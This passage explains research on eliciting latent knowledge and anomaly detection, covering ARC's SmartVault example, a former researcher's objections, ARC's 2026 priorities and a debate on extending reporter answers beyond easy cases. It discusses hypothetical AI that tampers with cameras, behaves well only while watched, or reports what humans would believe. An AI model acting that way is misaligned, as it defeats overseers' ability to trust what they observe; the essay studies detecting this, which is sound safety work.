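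### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and had become very sceptical of its plans by the time he left. He explained why in a series of posts that began with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), and ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define the usual reason so that it excludes tampering but includes unfamiliar ways of protecting the diamond. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. If no trusted night involved such robots, he finds it hard to believe a detector would pass this night and still flag a hacked camera. He expected false alarms even if the robber brought a slightly different drill. Others at ARC thought it would take something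 much stranger, but without a working algorithm they couldn't settle the disagreement. In a 2025 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed false alarms among the three objections that seemed most serious.

ARC's later proposal relies on half-finished tampering, which tends to leave the sensors in disagreement. Deleting half the actions in an honest plan may let the thief get the diamond, but then all the cameras show an empty pedestal. Deleting half the actions in a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one camera showing a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. A plan would be suspect if the predictor forecast contradictory pictures for any subset of the plan's actions. This test should allow the AI's robots, since half a swarm would lose the diamond without making the cameras disagree.

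Matolcsi thinks this idea is clever but has several objections. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, though he expects an efficient search could handle this. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and deleting half of its instructions might only mean that nobody turned up. If the robber attacks the cameras too, an honest AI has to defend them all. Carrying out only half of its defences would leave some cameras hacked and others working, so the honest plan would look like tampering. Matolcsi says ARC accepted this last objection and had no answer to it.

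He also asks what an explanation may take for granted. "Obama" often follows "Barack" in ordinary text, and an explanation of a language model has to treat this as a basic fact. But if "the model behaves well when people ask it to" could also be treated as a basic fact, the explanation would not reveal that a model behaves well only while people are watching.

ARC answered this more fully in 2026. It had once expected to accept some facts about calculations without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a calculation and to take only facts about the data from experience. It would also prefer those facts to be simple, like "Obama follows Barack", rather than facts like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC hasn't tested this on real networks, but it thinks the remaining difficulty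 is much smaller than the difficulty of explaining networks at all.

### ARC's priorities in 2026

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, another of Christiano's early posts on ARC's plan, divided the plan into three tasks: defining explanations, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour occurred because of a given explanation. Christiano expected significant progress on the first and third tasks within six months, and saw finding explanations as the main technical risk.

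The check has made less progress than he expected. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by an ARC researcher on the organisation's site, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is mostly set aside for now. The author, who doesn't speak for the whole organisation, reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, though many colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible.

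ARC now concentrates on estimating how networks behave without running them on sample inputs. Its *matching sampling principle* is that every network design has a method for calculating average behaviour from the weights that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. ARC already has such a method for one simple design. Trained networks contain much more structure than random ones. That structure may be impossible to recover from the finished network, so ARC hopes to record it as training adds it.

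The aim is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate. This requires an exact rule for scoring outcomes, which the same post calls the most neglected part of the plan. The post suggests that anomaly detection, if it worked, could help by distinguishing a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because somebody has hacked the cameras.

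Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *returning to arc* he describes its work as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, and he thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding such an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the work is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will learn this within 6 to 12 months. He still believes that explanations would let people define goals by the causes of what they observe, as in the vault. ARC has done little on this recently because he expects the main difficulty to be finding any explanations at all.

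## Can answers be extended from clear cases to unclear ones?

A reporter learns from questions that people can answer, and an anomaly detector learns from nights that people trust. Both are useful only if they also work beyond those cases. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a short post, claims that answers from clear cases can't be extended very far. The training data for ELK deliberately covers only factual questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. It leaves out questions such as whether to go ahead with a plan, so that people can learn the facts from the AI and decide for themselves. But when people meet something new enough, they revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. The data leaves out what people care about, so according to the post it can't teach an AI how to apply human concepts in situations far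 from the ones it covers.

Suppose the organisers of a paragliding event divide pilots into licensed and unlicensed. A very experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. No fact about this pilot is in doubt, but the organisers still have to decide which group to put the pilot in. The choice may depend on whether they care more about following the law or preventing accidents.

### From one new answer to all of them

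Proponents of this claim argue for it by supposing that someone has solved ELK and working out what would follow. They take a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault at the end?", and a set C of cases where it has a definite answer. Let T be the cases in C where the true answer is yes. People can answer perfectly within a smaller *easy set* E, and they can tell whether a case belongs to E. For the SmartVault, E might consist of the plans that use only one of the vault's moving parts.

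If R is the set of cases to which a reporter says yes, there are two requirements:

- The reporter is *conservative* if R lies entirely within T. It never says yes when the truth is no, although it may say no when the truth is yes.
- The reporter is *helpful* if R contains at least one case outside E.

Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. A reporter that always says no is conservative, and one that answers at random will almost certainly be helpful. The vault's owner needs a reporter that meets both, because she has to trust a yes about a plan she can't understand.

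The proponents also assume that the predictor computes something close to the answer, so that some simple function of its internal state is both conservative and helpful. For example, the function might output yes whenever the average activity of two particular neurons is high. Without an assumption like this, the predictor could be a giant lookup table, with no internal computation from which to read the answer. The proponents don't define "simple". A looser standard makes a suitable function more likely to exist but harder to find. The assumption is already a strong one for a predictor whose concepts differ from ours, because it means that part of the translation between its concepts and ours is short.

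One round with the diamond might go as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Moving parts the plan uses | Plans | Diamond really stays | Known yes answers at the start | Known yes answers after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Two | 200 | 120 | 0 | 30 |
| Three or more | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

People label the 100 plans in the first row. The supposed solution to ELK then produces a reporter that says yes to some of those plans and to 30 plans in the second row. Nobody can check the 30 new answers, but they must be right because the reporter is conservative. The owner can therefore add them to the training data as if people had labelled them:

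new E = E ∪ R.

The easy set now has 130 plans. If she trains a new predictor and reporter on this larger set, the reporter must correctly answer yes for at least one more plan. Even at one plan per round, she would find the remaining 390 yes answers within 390 rounds. She can then correctly answer no for every other plan. The process has reached a *fixed point*, where another round changes nothing, and she has correct answers for all 1,000 plans from 100 labels.

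The process could get stuck before reaching the fixed point if no available predictor computed anything useful about the remaining plans. The proponents suggest ways to obtain new predictors, such as adding sensors or training a network to predict the bottom half of each video frame from the top half. They don't prove that the process would always reach the fixed point.

They don't recommend the procedure either. They regard its result as a reason to doubt that any method could meet both requirements using a small set of easy labels. A reporter that could extend human concepts slightly beyond the labels could apparently keep extending them, and would end up applying them to situations that no human had ever considered. To do that as people would want, it would need to know what they value. Stopping in time would seem to require the same knowledge, because people mostly revise a concept when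 it no longer serves their goals.

The proponents looked for a formal contradiction and didn't find one. Even if they had, people could still come to understand a predictor by studying it piece by piece. The proponents also imagine a human mind, running on a computer, that learns an entirely new physics and then tells the rest of us whether the vault still contains a diamond. We could trust its answer because it would share our values and extend the concept much as we would.

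### Which cases belong in C

C seems to change meaning halfway through this argument. At first it contains only cases where the question has a definite answer, and the proponents let people narrow it, for example by excluding plans that grind the diamond to dust. But the surprising part concerns cases where people would have to revise what they mean by "diamond" or "vault".

One commenter who noticed the shift considers a plan that makes it unclear what counts as the vault. A reporter would have to work out that the owner's real question is whether she will be able to spend her diamond, and answer that. The commenter agrees that no reporter should be able to do this, but says C should never have included such a case. The argument also assumes that a useful predictor exists for every easy set between the first one and C. That becomes less plausible as C includes more doubtful cases, so strange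 results are unsurprising.

This objection removes most of the paradox. If C contains only clear cases, a reporter could answer all of them without learning anything about how people would revise their concepts. That is all Christiano and colleagues ask of narrow elicitation. Another commenter thinks there are many cases that people can't label, but where it is completely unambiguous what it would mean for the diamond to be there, and that ELK is mainly about these cases. The perfectly hidden robbery is one of them.

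The objection includes no way to keep the doubtful cases out. People can exclude them from C when they state the problem, but the SmartVault's planner doesn't mark which of its plans are doubtful. A third commenter suggests letting the reporter answer "ambiguous", since a true answer need not exist for every case. The reporter would have to identify easy cases, answer some hard but clear ones, and label the rest ambiguous. The planner could then choose a plan that gets a clear yes, much as ARC hopes to avoid unclear cases altogether. In the commenter's example, we can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding, for every possible arrangement of molecules, whether it is a person.

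Wrongly answering yes is worse than wrongly calling a case ambiguous, because the first mistake may lose the owner her diamond, while the second loses her a good plan. So the reporter only needs to recognise some region safely inside the clear one, not find the clear region's exact edge, though the region it recognises must be large enough to contain useful plans. The commenter concedes that there may be no way to test directly whether a case is ambiguous.

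### What repetition can add

Several readers object that repeating the procedure can't create information. Someone who had already drawn every conclusion the labels support would learn nothing by generating more labels themselves. The proponents accept this but reply that the rounds might be steps in one long inference from the original labels. The question then is how much those labels imply, which the objection doesn't settle.

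The reply works only if the new labels are as certain as the old ones. Suppose each new answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. In the diamond example, the first round adds 30 answers and the later rounds add 390. The chance that all 420 are right is then 0.99⁴²⁰, or about 1.5%. One commenter traces the whole paradox to treating a reporter's guesses as if they were as good as human labels. A reporter that became less confident as it moved away from the labelled cases would cause no paradox. The proponents liked this answer.

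They had also proposed training several reporters and accepting a yes only when all of them agree, which should turn a reliability of 99% into 99.9% or better. That works only if the reporters make different mistakes. In a commenter's counterexample, the cases are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the true answer is yes up to 0.5. Every reporter says yes to its own random half of the true cases, and every reporter also wrongly says yes between 0.50 and 0.51. Each of them gives a false yes in only 1% of cases. But with ten reporters, the true cases on which they all agree make up only

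0.5 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0005

of the range, while the false ones still make up 0.01. About 95% of the unanimous yes answers are therefore wrong. In the vault, the shared mistake could be a hack that no human labeller knows about. The proponents suggested giving each reporter different sensors, such as a camera, a laser scanner and a microphone, but a thief who could deceive every sensor would still produce a shared mistake.

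The process might also continue forever without making useful progress. In the proponents' second example, a reporter reads the internal state of a translation model to decide whether Hungarian essays are about astrology. A commenter imagines that the easy set contains simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. In each round, the reporter learns to delete one more blank space from the end of an essay before judging it. It can then correctly judge essays that are one character longer, so it meets both requirements in every round, even though it learns only to ignore blank spaces. The proponents replied that one could require each round to answer a fixed share of the remaining cases. They admit that this is a much stronger guarantee, and it is also much harder to believe that any method could provide it.

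The same commenter thinks the argument doesn't need repetition. Two worlds could have the same human labels in every easy case, while the true answer in some other case is yes in one world and no in the other. A reporter that has only the labels and must never wrongly say yes has to say no to that case in both worlds. The proponents replied that this reasoning would rule out all learning, because photographs labelled "cat" and "dog" always fit some other distinction too, yet classifiers usually learn the intended one. But those classifiers are allowed to make mistakes. The commenter seems to be right about the strict requirement, because labels alone can't guarantee that a conservative reporter will say anything new.

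The human simulator, for example, fits the labels but isn't conservative, because it outputs "yes" on the night of a perfect hack. The argument assumes a method that would rule out the human simulator, but finding such a method is the hardest part of ELK.

### The mirror-imaged dog

A commenter had suggested that the easy cases might be enough to teach a system when to stop. In their best reply, the proponents imagine robotic surgery on a pet dog. One possible plan would turn the dog's entire body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look well and all its organs would work. But many molecules in living things are either left-handed or right-handed, and the mirrored dog would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of this property of molecules would be baffled. Even someone who examined the body would find nothing wrong with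 the organs.

If a plan would mirror a dog and the owner asks only "Is the dog healthy?", she would want the system to refuse to answer. But the system has to learn that moving or turning a dog doesn't affect its health, even in positions that never occurred in training, and mirroring is another simple geometrical change. Mirroring the diamond in the vault would be harmless, because nobody cares whether the stone is mirrored. The proponents conclude that a system would need to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to recognize that mirroring matters for one and not the other. Forbidding all mirroring would rule out this plan, but they expect that another plan would raise the same problem.

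One commenter proposed that the system detect unfamiliar cases and give no answer on them. The proponents agree with this idea, but they think the cases have to be unfamiliar in ways that matter to people. In the paragliding example, if every pilot in the easy set had either both a licence and experience or neither, the system could give no answer about someone who had only one of them. But as the commenter points out, the unlicensed pilots might also all have been called John, Sarah or Kelly, and the system shouldn't treat a pilot's name as important.

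The dog example doesn't quite prove this, because mirroring also has different physical effects on the dog and the diamond. A diamond's atomic lattice is identical to its mirror image, so a mirrored diamond behaves almost exactly as before, while a mirrored dog reacts differently to almost everything it eats. A predictor that forecasts the following weeks could represent this difference without any information about what people want. The owner could also ask "Will the dog be able to eat?" or "Will it be alive in two months?", which have clear answers. The proponents acknowledge that such ordinary questions would expose the plan, but someone has to think to ask them.

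Which physical differences the system should report still depends on what people care about. All surgery changes a dog's future. Removing a tumour may change it a great deal, and even shaving a patch of fur affects how well the dog keeps warm. A system that gave no answer for any dog whose future had changed would be useless, so it needs some way of ranking the changes.

The labels provide part of this ranking. When people call a shaved dog healthy and a dog that has stopped eating ill, they are answering factual questions, but their answers also show something about what they care about. The data therefore contains some information about values, but only for differences that occur in the easy cases. Every dog that anyone has labelled had molecules of the same handedness, so the labels don't show whether reversing the handedness would matter.

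Stuart Armstrong told AXRP that a concept sometimes has one clear extension, sometimes several, and sometimes a mixture. The mirrored dog seems to be a mixed case. Almost any owner who understood the plan would reject it, but some would call the dog ill and others a healthy animal with nothing to eat.

### Recognising the edge with other concepts

The commenter whose suggestion prompted the dog example granted that the question of the dog's health might have no clear answer, but expected that, under fairly weak assumptions, some region around any set of training cases would definitely not extend too far. That region would include at least whatever follows logically from the training cases. A reporter could answer only within it, without any information about why people might care about the cases beyond it. This weakens the proponents' dilemma, since a reporter can be designed to stop early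 as a precaution. However, such a reporter may also give no answer about harmless plans, and a region limited to logical consequences might not include the hidden robbery.

To go further, the reporter needs some measure of how far a case is from the familiar ones. Because the predictor's concepts differ from ours, a case can be far away in the predictor's variables but close in human terms, or the reverse. Suppose the predictor tracks only atoms. Carrying the diamond across the vault changes the position of every atom in the diamond, but for people it remains the same diamond in the same vault. A blood clot that travels from a dog's leg to its lungs is a tiny part of the animal, but it may kill the dog. The reporter could instead measure distance in human terms, but it would first need the translation whose limits it was trying to find.

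This problem is more serious for some concepts than others. In the Game of Life, a reporter with exact patterns for a glider could answer "yes" when one appeared with plenty of empty space around it, and "ambiguous" when anything was about to hit it. It could identify a large set of clear cases without any information about why people care about gliders. The diamond is nearly as easy if people can list the few things they might mean by "still here", because the reporter can then answer "yes" only when all of them hold. "Healthy" is much harder. Its list would have to include being able to digest the available food, and someone who had never heard of mirrored molecules might not think to add that.

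The reporter could instead describe the unfamiliar difference and let the owner decide whether it matters. She could learn in a few minutes that molecules have a handedness and that the surgery would reverse it. This might not be possible if the difference could be described only with concepts that people had never formed. But the reporter could still report that the dog would starve, if the predictor had forecast that far ahead.
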